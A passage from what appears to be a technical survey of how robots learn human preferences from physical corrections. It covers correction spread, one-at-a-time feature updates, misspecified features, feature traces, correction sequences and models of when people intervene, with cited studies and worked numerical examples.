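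The robot could also ask the person how far a correction should spread. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), people describe a change in words, and the change can apply to the whole trajectory, the area around a part of the body or particular waypoints. Local changes in speed or force fade with distance along a Gaussian curve, much like the kernel. *ExTraCT* (2024), which also takes corrections in words, moves only the waypoints within a fixed radius of the object mentioned. The radius was chosen by experiment, and the paper suggests that a future version could adapt it to the surroundings and the person's preferences. Both systems change the trajectory without learning weights, but a robot could use the changed trajectory as its estimate of the intended one.

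### Learning without extrapolating along the path

Other methods don't guess the rest of the path. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), the robot uses only the segment the person changed. It learns a cost function that gives this segment a lower cost than the original segment or slightly deformed versions of the correction. The designer still has to choose a matrix, but it shapes the deformed versions, not the person's trajectory.

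*Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) uses only the direction of a correction. The method assumes that a small enough change in this direction would lower the true cost. It uses the robot's dynamics to calculate how the change would affect the rest of the motion, so it needs no norm. Since the cost is a weighted sum of features, the assumption gives a linear inequality on the weights. The robot discards the feasible weights that violate this inequality and picks its next weights from those that remain.

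They compared this method with one that extrapolates a trajectory and applies the usual update rule. In simulation, they used the velocity norm's matrix to extrapolate. Then, in a user study, 17 people pressed keys to teach a simulated two-joint arm to avoid an obstacle and a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) to fly through a gate.

| Game | Success, direction only | Success, extrapolation | Corrections per success, direction only | Corrections per success, extrapolation |
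|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 98% | 80% | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Quadrotor | 94% | 82% | 3.3 | 12.2 |

These differences are all statistically significant, but extrapolation may not have caused them. The two methods also update the weights differently, and the extrapolating robot measured the size of a correction by how long the person held down a key, which is harder to control than moving an arm by hand.

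Another explanation, from Jin and colleagues, is that people overshoot. A correction that helps when the robot is far from the desired motion can be too large when the robot is close. In their pendulum simulation, regret rose sharply after about 30 corrections of size 0.00125, but not with corrections of size 0.001. Using only the correction's direction avoids this problem, but a correction in the wrong direction can permanently remove the true weights from the feasible set. To reduce this risk, the robot can average several corrections before each cut to the set.

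### Spreading a correction over a map

*Learning User Preferences from Corrections on State Lattices* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) spreads corrections over places instead of time steps. Its simulated mobile robot plans routes across the University of Waterloo campus, which is divided into 2,752 square cells. Each cell has its own weight, with 1 as the neutral value. The person redraws the part of a route they dislike, so the robot has the whole corrected path without extrapolating. But if it changed only the weights of the cells on the original and corrected paths, its next route might run right beside the one the person rejected.

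The robot therefore chooses the weights that minimise

λ Σ (wᵢ − wⱼ)² + (1 − λ) Σ (wᵢ − 1)²,

while making every corrected path cheaper than the one it replaced. The first sum is over pairs of neighbouring cells, so a larger λ spreads what the robot has learned over a wider area. The second sum keeps weights close to neutral. The full formula also includes weights on manoeuvres such as left turns.

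Wilde and colleagues ran 24 trials of 20 rounds each. The median cost on the training routes ended up 9% above the optimum with λ = 0 and 1% above it with λ = 0.5. On routes the robot had not trained on, these two settings did not clearly differ. With λ = 0.99, the results were worse than with 0.5 on both sets of routes, because the robot overestimated the size of the areas. As in Zhang and Dragan's simulation, some spread can help, but too much does harm.

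These trials used simulated people whose preferences covered patches of neighbouring cells, so some spreading was likely to help. Wilde and colleagues justify the patches by noting that people in their earlier studies usually had preferences about areas rather than single spots.

A later correction can also undo this kind of spread. If the robot extends a penalty too far, the person can draw a route through the wrongly penalised area, and the robot has to find weights that give this route a lower cost than its own. When the robot instead extrapolates along a path, it treats its guess as though the person had supplied it. But a map of cells is hard to use for an arm, because dividing the range of each of seven joints into only ten parts would give ten million cells.

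### Choosing a norm in practice

For a smooth arm trajectory in a nearly empty scene, the velocity norm is a reasonable default. A kernel makes more sense in a cluttered scene because the designer can narrow it without restricting the correction to a single waypoint. Very precise work may need a narrow spread even without clutter, because the part that needs correcting may be brief. Singh and colleagues, whose robot learned when to adjust its actions, found that the adjustment was active for only 8.5% of time steps while the robot practised inserting a marker and 21.3% while it practised stacking cups.

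If the spread is wrong, the extrapolated trajectory and the next plan usually show it:

| Where to look | Spread too narrow | Spread too wide |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated trajectory | The arm jerks out and back | Parts that were already fine also move |
| Weights | The relevant weight changes slowly, and any learned smoothness weight drops sharply | Weights for objects far from the correction change |
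| Next plan | The same fault remains, so the person repeats the correction | A new fault appears somewhere else |

A low learning rate can also make people repeat a correction, so the designer should look at the extrapolated trajectory before widening the kernel. After changing the width, the designer should tune the learning rate again.

The kernel's formula suggests a starting value for σ. Ignoring the effect of the fixed ends, a waypoint 2σ steps from the corrected one moves about 14% as far. If the path passes another object k waypoints away, setting σ to k/2 therefore leaves the path there almost unchanged. The robot already needs to know where objects are to compute its features, so it could choose σ separately for each correction. This rule of thumb could make the spread too narrow if the person wanted to change the path near both objects.

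Narrowing the spread does not help if the correction changes more than one feature at a single waypoint. Suppose the person drags the cup away from the laptop and accidentally lifts it a few centimetres. Even a robot that moves only this waypoint will lower its estimate of how much they mind height.

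## Which part of a correction the person meant

Suppose the robot keeps the cup upright but carries it too high. The person pushes the arm down, and the push also tips the cup a little. If both features run from 0 to 1, the height might fall from 0.8 on the planned trajectory to 0.5 on the extrapolated one, while the tilt rises from 0.1 to 0.3. With a learning rate of 1, the usual update raises the weight on height by 0.3, which is what the person wanted. But it also lowers the weight on tilt by 0.2, say from a correct value of 0.5 to 0.3, and the robot may then tip the cup for the rest of the motion. The person then has to push again to fix the tilt, which may change the height.

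Losey and colleagues call the usual update all-at-once learning. They compare it with one-at-a-time learning, in which the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, the weight on height would still rise by 0.3, and the weight on tilt would stay at 0.5.

### Finding the feature the person meant

One-at-a-time learning assumes that at any given moment the person is trying to change a single feature, though they may switch to another at the next time step. The robot has to work out which one. Suppose the person thinks the weight on feature i is wrong. Changing this weight would change the robot's best trajectory, and with it the trajectory's features, in the direction

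J_i = ∂φ(ξ_R)/∂w_i.

A perfect corrector would change the features in exactly this direction, or in the opposite direction if the weight is too high. Real people do so only roughly. Losey and colleagues therefore give the observed change, Δ = φ(ξ_I) − φ(ξ_R), the probability

P(Δ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i·Δ|),

and the robot picks the feature for which this is highest.

To calculate J_i, the robot would have to find out how its best trajectory responds to a small change in each weight, which takes too long during a push. Losey and colleagues simplify this by assuming that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature, so J_i has only one nonzero entry. If the features are equally sensitive, the most probable feature is the one that changed most. The robot keeps the observed change in that feature, treats every other change as zero, and applies the usual update.

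The assumption about J_i can fail when one feature is hard to change without another. Suppose the arm can hardly lower the cup without tipping it. Raising the weight on height by one unit lowers the best trajectory's height by 1 but adds 0.5 to its tilt. Raising the weight on tilt by one unit reduces the tilt by 0.5 but adds 0.5 to the height. A push lowers the cup by 0.3 and adds 0.35 to its tilt. The full formula gives height a score of 0.3 + 0.175 = 0.475 and tilt a score of 0.15 + 0.175 = 0.325, so it correctly picks height. The simplified rule picks tilt because 0.35 is more than 0.3, and it lowers the weight on tilt, which was already correct.

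Which feature changed most also depends on the units. In the earlier example with the mug, the velocity norm lowered the laptop count by 3 and raised the mug count by 2. With the smoothness weight fixed, one-at-a-time learning would update only the laptop weight, so the robot would not learn to favor being near the mug. But at most three waypoints can be near the laptop and two near the mug. If the designer scaled both features to run from 0 to 1, each would change by 1, and the robot would have no basis for choosing between them.

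### A noisy person and twelve real ones

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in a simulation. A point robot carried coffee for a person who wanted it closer to the table and didn't care how far it was from their body. When the simulated person corrected the robot perfectly, both rules gave the same result. When the person was noisy, their pushes varied at random and tended to pull the robot towards them. The noisy person corrected the all-at-once robot during 5.24 time steps on average, and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56. The early pushes had taught the all-at-once robot to come closer to the person, who then had to undo this.

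The size of this benefit depends on how Losey and colleagues designed the noise. They included the kind of mistake that one-at-a-time learning filters out, so their study with people is a better test.

Twelve people, all but one with a technical background, corrected a JACO2 arm carrying a cup. In one task, the arm carried the cup too high, so only the weight on height was wrong. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle, so the weights on height and angle were both wrong. The participants saw the desired motion beforehand and knew which features the robot had, which rule it was using and how the rules differed.

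| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and tilt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Tilt of the final plan | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Height of the final plan | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
| Force and time the person spent | No significant difference | No significant difference |

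When only one weight was wrong, one-at-a-time learning did worse than all-at-once learning on the feature people were trying to fix (p < 0.001), which surprised Losey and colleagues. Perhaps a downward push sometimes changed the tilt more than the height. The one-at-a-time robot would then have updated only the weight on tilt and ignored the evidence about height, while the all-at-once robot would have learned something about height from every push. When both weights were wrong, this advantage of all-at-once learning seems to have mattered less than the mistakes people made with one feature while fixing the other.

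Participants thought the one-at-a-time robot was better at updating what they wanted to change (p = 0.031) and thought they had to undo fewer mistakes with it (p < 0.01). But they did not feel significantly more successful, and unlike the simulated person, they did not save any effort. They knew which rule the robot was using, so their expectations may also have affected the ratings.

Learning one weight at a time is therefore sensible when several weights may be wrong and pushes are imprecise. If the designer knows that only one weight is in doubt, holding the others constant and learning that one from every push would be simpler.

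### When the robot lacks the feature

Both rules can change only the weights on features the robot has. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) consider a person who pushes the robot's arm away from their body. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people, and the push happens to lower the arm slightly. The robot therefore learns to stay close to the table. One-at-a-time learning leads to the same mistake, because distance from the table changed most among the features the robot has.

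Keeping a probability for every set of weights does not help either, because Bayesian updating shows which candidate fits best even if none fits well. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot estimate β, the reliability parameter in the noisy-choice formula, along with the weights. The most probable β is high for weights that make the person's guidance look like a good choice, and if no weights do, it is low for all of them. Since β and the weights affect the formula only through their product, the robot fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 to compare values of β.

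Suppose we add a fourth path, (3, 8), to the three from the earlier example, which had laptop exposures and lengths of (3, 6), (1, 7) and (0, 10). The person demonstrates this new path because it stays away from their body, but to the robot it is just as exposed as its own path and longer. The four paths have an average exposure of 1.75 and an average length of 7.75, so the person's path costs more than average under any weights that are not negative. Raising β therefore makes their choice less probable, and the most probable β is 0. At β = 0, each path has a probability of 1/4 whatever the weights are, so the robot learns nothing about the weights. If the person had chosen (1, 7), their path would have had the lowest cost under equal weights, and the most probable β for those weights would have been very high.

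The robot can then set a threshold for β. If no weights reach it, the robot may stop and ask the person what they meant, or ignore the guidance and carry on.

### Confidence in demonstrations

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies this idea to both channels. The robot learns from a demonstration after it ends, so it has time to compare many combinations of weights and β. The experiments used three features: efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. The robot considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. It replaced the sum over all trajectories with a sum over 1,500 trajectories that a planner had optimised for randomly chosen weights. This sample has no theoretical justification, as the paper acknowledges, but it covers a wide range of plausible motions.

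Twelve people guided a JACO arm holding a cup from a cupboard shelf to just above a table. The results table shows what the robot inferred in four cases.

| What people tried to do | Feature known? | From one demonstration | From all 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct and confident for 10 of the 12 | Correct, but less confident |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in all weights | Even lower confidence |
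| The same, from another starting position | No | Sometimes confident that they meant the laptop | Low confidence, leaning towards the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer | Correct and fairly confident |

The first two cases went as intended. In the first, the most probable β fell from about 100 for one good demonstration to about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had come too close to the laptop. The robot still found the right weights.

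The third case shows the method's main weakness. From the new starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot could explain these paths well, but incorrectly, as attempts to avoid the laptop. Other people took the shortest path around their body and ignored the laptop, and the robot had low confidence in its explanation of these demonstrations. More varied demonstrations can therefore reveal a missing feature that a single one would not.

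In the last case the robot had the right feature, but people did not optimise it as the formula expects. The feature added up the distance to the table at every waypoint, so the best path drops straight down and then slides along just above the table, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A low β can therefore mean either that the robot lacks a feature or that it measures the feature differently from how people think about it, and the method cannot distinguish the two.

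### Confidence in corrections

During a push, the robot has no time to compare every combination of weights and β. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β without considering the weights. They assume the person first decides how the features should change and then makes that change with as little effort as possible. If a much smaller push would have had the same effect on the known features, the person probably wanted something else.

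Let u_H be the person's push and u* the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of joint torques in the push, here seven, and λ is the cost of effort. For example, take λ = 1 and suppose the person pushes straight down on an arm that is too high. If their push has a squared size of 4.1 and the smallest possible one 4.0, β̂ is 7/0.2 = 35. If they push mostly sideways, with a squared size of 9, when a push of squared size 2 would have lowered the arm just as far, β̂ is 7/14 = 0.5.

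The robot also needs to know which values of β̂ count as low. Bobu and colleagues collected corrections from people whose aims they knew and calculated β̂ for each, both with and without the relevant feature in the robot's list. From the two resulting distributions, the robot can estimate the probability p that a known feature explains a new correction. It then uses p to scale the usual update:

w ← w − ηp(φ(ξ_I) − φ(ξ_R)).

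At p = 1 this is the ordinary update, and at p = 0 the weights stay the same. The full formula for p also includes the feature change and the new weights, so the robot has to solve for the weights numerically. Since people often change several features by accident, the robot estimates β̂ separately for each feature.

The recorded corrections came from 12 people who had not given the demonstrations. They adjusted the arm's height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup while the arm followed a fixed trajectory. β̂ was usually close to zero when the robot lacked the feature they were correcting, and significantly higher when it had that feature (p = 0.0017). The values varied widely when the robot had the feature, probably because some people pushed more precisely than others. People also changed features they had not meant to change, and these changes were large enough to mislead a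 robot that learned from every push.

In the user study, 12 people corrected an arm that either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in only half of the tasks. The table compares learning with an estimated β and with a fixed β.

| Measure | Feature known | Feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
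| Distance the weights moved during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.158) | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but no significant difference in whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction about tilt still holds the cup at an angle, and the method only keeps it from making another part of its behavior worse.

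The study probably tested the method under favorable conditions. The distributions of β̂ came from corrections of similar features on the same arm. A designer who added a feature would have to collect new examples. A clumsy push meant to correct a known feature also gives a low β̂, so the robot should learn more slowly from people who push imprecisely. The study found no sign of this, but a larger one might.

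### What confidence measures in each channel

The robot tests a demonstration by checking whether any of its weights would make the whole path a good one, but it tests a correction by checking only whether the push was an efficient way to change the features. The second test is much faster, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of features, while the number of weight combinations multiplies with each new feature. But it is also more likely to give the wrong answer. Suppose the person's arm is above the robot's, and they push the robot straight down to make room for their own arm. That push is also a perfectly efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table, so β̂ would be high, and the robot would wrongly learn, with full confidence, that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

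The correction test also depends on the extrapolation. Both the observed feature values and the smallest push that could produce them come from trajectories that the robot deforms using its chosen norm. If the norm happens to make the deformed path pass other objects, the robot looks for the smallest push that reproduces the feature values of that accidental path. Demonstrations avoid this problem because they need no norm.

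People have more chances to look unreliable in a demonstration than in a correction, because the robot judges the whole path against its features. In the table task, the robot needed several demonstrations before it could recognise a preference it already had the right feature for.

### Teaching a missing feature

Once the robot detects that it cannot explain a correction, it could ask for demonstrations and train a neural network on them, but each demonstration would have to teach it both what matters and how much. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* that people first teach the missing feature on its own.

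A person can teach the robot a feature with feature traces. They put the arm somewhere the feature is strong and move it to where the feature is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, they start with the gripper directly above the laptop and lead the arm away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in other directions and from other heights. The person may deliberately start a trace in a bad position, so it can give the robot information about places that a good demonstration would avoid.

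The person does not have to provide any numbers. The robot only assumes that the feature value falls along each trace, so every earlier configuration should have a higher value than every later one. For any two configurations s and s′, a neural network φ gives this ordering the probability

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))),

which is the noisy-choice formula with two options, applied to feature values instead of costs. Training makes the observed orderings as probable as possible. It also encourages all the starting points to have similar values, near 1, and all the end points to have similar values, near 0.

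A few traces provide a lot of training data. The traces in the experiments averaged 39 configurations, and one trace of this length contains 741 pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 pairs, plus 90 comparisons between their starting points and between their end points.

The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the correction it could not explain. It updates the weights with one-at-a-time learning, and the feature that changed most is now normally the new one.

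In tests with an expert teacher and a real arm, the robot learned most of six features well. The hardest to learn was a feature that penalises passing between two objects. For every amount of data tested, this method produced a cost function closer to the true one than a neural network trained on demonstrations did, even though the demonstrations contained 61 configurations on average, more than the traces.

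Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. With ten traces per feature, their features were far more accurate than an untrained network and not significantly less accurate than the expert's (p = 0.096). Cost functions built from these features were also more accurate than those from the network trained on demonstrations, even though an expert had given the demonstrations on a real arm. But an expert gave the corrections that set the weights, so no novice taught the robot a whole cost function.

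The participants also knew which feature to teach. Someone who has just pushed the arm away may know they felt uncomfortable but not whether the cause was its distance, speed or elbow. Bobu and colleagues note that people might not know how to teach an abstract feature such as comfort, and that features with sudden jumps would be awkward to trace.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to a robot that starts with no features. People teach each feature with traces, then demonstrate the task to teach the weights. This usually worked better than learning everything from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in the simulator. Errors in the learned features may matter more when the robot has no hand-written features to rely on.

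### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Feature traces can be ambiguous in the same way as corrections. If a cup stands beside the laptop, every trace that leads away from the laptop also leads away from the cup. More traces of the same kind will not show which object the person meant.

In October 2026, Ngui and colleagues proposed that people could edit the environment instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. The path's length, the arm's posture and its height above the table stay the same, so they can't explain the edit. If the person moves the laptop but not the cup, the laptop must be what mattered.

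People can make these edits in extended reality, where they see a virtual robot and virtual objects. They can slide a laptop across the table or swap an empty cup for a full one, and the virtual arm cannot damage anything even if it starts in a bad position.

Ngui and colleagues compared the original feature-trace network with new models that can learn from both kinds of trace. Their relational model describes each object by its type, its attributes and its position relative to the gripper. In this model, moving the laptop left is the same as moving the gripper right, so it can treat both kinds of trace alike. Two graph models instead represent the scene as a network of connected points and learn which relations matter.

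| What the robot had to learn | From moving the robot | From moving the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a laptop | All models learned it, one graph model only with more data | Only the relational model learned it accurately |
| Avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it | No model separated the laptop from the cup | The relational model did |

In the second task, every model trained on traces of the robot's motion learned to avoid the area where the laptop and the cup had first stood. With environment edits, the relational model learned to avoid the laptop wherever it was. The graph models learned to avoid too wide an area around it, and the original network failed to connect the feature to the laptop. The robot therefore needed both the right type of guidance and a model that could use it.

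A third test used only traces of the robot's motion. The robot had to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. Ngui and colleagues added traces with the closed cup, where the feature was supposed to stay constant. The original network had no information about the cup and learned the same feature in both cases, while the graph models made almost no error with the closed cup. The relational model handled the ambiguous scene best and the graph models seemed better at attributes, so the best model depended on the preference.

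Ngui and colleagues supplied all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study. They knew which object mattered and could move it without disturbing anything else. Someone in a kitchen might push the laptop and the cup aside together, making it unclear again which one mattered. They might also move the laptop because it was too close to the table's edge, and the robot would then identify the right object but the wrong reason. Environment edits also cannot teach preferences about the motion itself, such as its speed, so they supplement corrections of the robot but don't replace them.

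### Asking about one feature

A robot can also have the right feature and still not know whether the person cares about it. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget about the laptop. Their paths then pass the laptop at varying distances, just as they would if the person did not care about the distance.

In May 2026, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, described a robot that notices such features and asks about them. They give each feature its own reliability β_i, so that

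P(ξ) ∝ exp(−Σ β_i w_i φ_i(ξ)).

If β_i is close to zero, the demonstrations look the same whatever the weight w_i is, so they cannot reveal it.

To find these features, the robot measures how much each one varies between demonstrations. A feature should vary less when the person is controlling it than when they are neglecting it. The threshold for high variation differs between features, so the robot compares each feature's variation with that of simulated people who either optimise the feature or ignore it. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assumes a high β_i for the named feature and a low β_i for the others. It assumes the reverse for the original demonstrations.

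In a user study, 12 people led a Franka arm by hand after three kinds of request. The robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed the motion it was planning, or named the feature. The table gives the change in the true cost of the motions the robot preferred afterwards, as a fraction of the full range of costs among the test trajectories.

| Request | Change in true cost | Workload, out of 100 | People who preferred it |
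|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | +0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showing the planned motion | +0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Naming the feature | −0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the request that named the feature lowered the cost, and its advantage over the others was significant (p < 0.001). The requests did not differ significantly in workload or preference. But the advantage came largely from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When it treated them all alike, naming the feature raised the cost by 0.017, much like the other requests. When it used the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences in cost were not significant. The weighting makes sense only if the robot knows what the person was paying attention to, and asking about a feature gives it reason to think it does. In the study, the robot always named the right feature, which it might not do in practice.

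People changed their behaviour when they heard the feature's name. Most said they had focused on it, and the other features varied more than before, but so did the named feature. Merker and colleagues found that people had understood the request in two ways. When the robot was unsure about the distance to the laptop, some people showed it a safe working distance, while others kept the arm as far away as they could.

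This method learns from demonstrations, but a similar question could help with an ambiguous push. If someone's push both lowers and tips the cup, the robot could ask whether they meant to change its height or its tilt. This may be easier to answer clearly than a request for a new demonstration, because the push has already shown which way each feature would change.

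## Several corrections, and the moment the person steps in

The usual update assumes corrections are independent once we know the person's weights, so the robot can multiply their probabilities. This assumption fails when people plan more than one push ahead.

In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), Li, Canberk and colleagues describe two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards the wrong basket. The person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the correct basket squeezes the bag, and pushing the second arm restores its shape.

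The next table gives invented numbers for this case. A careful person has a weight of 2 on distance from the right basket and 3 on squeezing. A careless person has the same weight on distance but 0 on squeezing.

| Motion | Distance from basket | Squeezing | Cost, careful person | Cost, careless person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's plan | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| After the first push | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
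| After the second push | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot treats each push as a comparison between the motion before it and the motion after it, with β = 1. The first push has a probability of 0.27 if the person is careful and 0.88 if they are careless. For the second push, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.50. The products are 0.26 and 0.44, so the robot concludes that the person probably doesn't mind squeezing the bag, even though they made the second push just to undo the squeezing. Its belief is even less accurate between the two pushes, when it might replan and squeeze the bag harder.

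If the robot does not replan between the two pushes, the linear update lowers the weight on squeezing after the first push and raises it by the same amount after the second. The robot then learns about the basket but nothing about the bag. It would learn the same if it waited until the end and compared only the final motion with its original plan. In both cases it misses that the second push was worth making only for someone who cares about the bag.

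### Scoring the whole sequence

Li, Canberk and colleagues assume that people care about the final motion, but also about the motions along the way and about their own effort. They deform the robot's trajectory after each push, starting from the result of the previous one, which gives the trajectories ξ¹ to ξᴷ after K pushes. Written as a cost, the score of a sequence is

S(w) = Σ αᴷ⁻ⁱ w·φ(ξⁱ) + γ Σ ‖uⁱ‖²,

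where uⁱ is the i-th push. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the earlier trajectories count. At α = 0 only the final one matters, and at α = 1 they all matter equally. The number γ is the price of effort. The probability of a sequence is proportional to exp(−S(w)).

In the grocery example, take α = 0.5 and let each push cost 0.5 in effort. If the person could have done nothing, stopped after the first push or made both, the scores are:

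| Sequence | Careful person | Careless person |
|---|---|---|
| No push | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| First push only | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Both pushes | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Making both pushes is the best choice for a careful person. A careless person would have stopped after the first, because the second takes effort and gains them nothing.

The robot turns the scores into probabilities by comparing what the person did with the best they could have done. If S*(w) is the lowest possible score for K pushes under the weights w, the probability is approximately exp(S*(w) − S(w)). This gives 1 for the careful person and e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 for the careless one, so the evidence now favours the right answer.

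This is again Laplace's method, but unlike the usual update, it requires the robot to find the best sequence separately for each set of weights. The search is slow because it covers both when to push and how hard. Li, Canberk and colleagues sample the times at random and then optimise the forces. S* depends on the robot's initial plan but not on anything the person does, so the robot can calculate it in advance for a list of candidate weights. During the task, it only has to score the pushes it receives. However, the list has to be short, and a new initial plan would need new calculations.

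They compared the sequence method with an independent version and with one that used only the final trajectory. In a remote study, 15 people used the arrow keys to steer simulated robots in a web browser. The sequence method was the most accurate, but with a single robot the final-trajectory method worked about as well, because people could fix nearly everything by the end. With two robots that had to stay in formation, the final-trajectory method was much less accurate.

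In the in-person study, nine people pushed two Franka arms carrying a grocery bag, five times each. The robot had to pick the right weights from three candidates, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

| Method | Accuracy | Episodes identified correctly, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82.22% | 37 |
| Final trajectory only | 53.33% | 24 |
| Independent corrections | 31.11% | 14 |

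The independent method did no better than guessing. In some cases its best estimate of the weights was right at first but became wrong as more corrections came in, because the method treated each push that squeezed or stretched the bag as evidence that the bag's shape was unimportant.

The task suited the sequence method. Nobody could fix the basket without disturbing the bag, and participants had instructions to minimise their effort, as the model assumes. Choosing among three candidates is also much easier than estimating weights. For one arm carrying a cup past a laptop, a single push is often enough, and the simpler methods may then work just as well. The sequence matters more if someone tips the cup while lowering it and then levels it with a second push.

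### Leaving the robot alone is also a choice

People who correct a robot also choose when to start. In the off-switch example from Jeon and colleagues, pressing the switch is informative because the person could have left it alone. Someone who watches the arm for ten seconds and does nothing has passed up many chances to step in, so the robot can learn something about the cost of what it was doing, just as it might from the person's choice of a push over a full demonstration.

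Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, express this as a threshold. A person leaves the robot alone while its behaviour is good enough and steps in when it is not. If Q_w(x, u) is the long-run cost of action u in state x, then

- Q_w(x, u) ≤ B while the person leaves the robot alone
- Q_w(x, u) > B for a short stretch just before they step in.

The correction itself adds a third condition, that the person's action costs less than the other actions available at that moment.

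Suppose the arm approaches the laptop over four time steps, with closeness values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. Let the cost of allowing it to continue be the laptop weight times the closeness, and let B be 2. If the person steps in at the fourth step, the weight must be more than 2, because 1.0 was too close, and at most about 3.3, because they accepted 0.6. If the robot used only the push and treated it only as an improvement, it would have no upper limit on the weight.

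Real people do not have such a sharp threshold. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE* (short for model-based intervention learning), make the decision probabilistic:

P(step in) = Φ(Q̄ − Q_w(x, u_H) − c).

Here u_H is the action the person would take, and Q̄ is the average long-run cost of what they expect the robot to do. They have to predict the robot's next action because they cannot see it in advance. The number c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. People are more likely to step in if they think the robot will hit the jar, and more likely still if the jar is glass rather than plastic.

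In the laptop example, let the gap between the two costs be the weight times the closeness, with c = 2. The table gives the probability of each outcome for three weights, leaving out the small chance that the person steps in at the first step.

| Laptop weight | Steps in at second step | At third | At fourth | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
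| 6 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Of these weights, stepping in at the third step is most probable under a weight of 6, stepping in at the fourth under a weight of 3, and never stepping in under a weight of 0. The robot can draw these conclusions before it knows where the person will push the arm.

### Does the extra evidence help?

Spencer and colleagues tested their method on a one-tenth-scale car driving around a sharp corner. The car's cost function was a weighted sum of features, such as distance to the nearest obstacle and path curvature. One version learned from both the driver's corrections and the stretches without corrections, while another only copied the corrections. The copying version stopped crashing sooner, after 223 time steps of human driving rather than 311, but it ended up weaving. Its final steering scored 0.0217 for jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for the other version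 and 0.0114 for the human driver. Corrections are largely abrupt recoveries, so a car that learns only from them gets few examples of normal driving.

Korkmaz and Bıyık used their model to train a policy instead of a cost function. A six-joint arm had to put an octagonal block through a tight hole, and a person could take over at any time with a game controller. After 12 attempts with such interventions, the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while three methods without a model of when people step in hardly improved. In a study with ten people, the model also predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier ones.

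However, the model accounts only for the current moment. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. They also assume that people can accurately predict what the robot will do, which someone new to it probably can't.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether people step in because of what the robot is doing at that moment. Eight people supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded time steps. The robot's actions were about as good when people stepped in as when they did not. But in the stretch before people stepped in, the robot had stopped getting closer to success or had moved further away from it. This fits the observation in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) that people tend to take over when a robot struggles to enter a difficult part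 of a task.

They therefore propose a different rule, in which people are likely to step in when the long-run cost has not fallen enough over the last k time steps. When simulated people followed this rule, six learning methods ranked in the same order as they did with four real people. The ranking matched the one from real people less well when the simulated people reacted to single bad actions, as in a model from *RLIF* (2023).

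If this is right, a robot should take a correction to mean that its last few seconds of motion, taken together, were not good enough, rather than that its last action was wrong. An arm carrying a cup past a laptop may get steadily closer to its destination and still be corrected, so progress has to be measured by the person's own cost function, which the robot is trying to learn.

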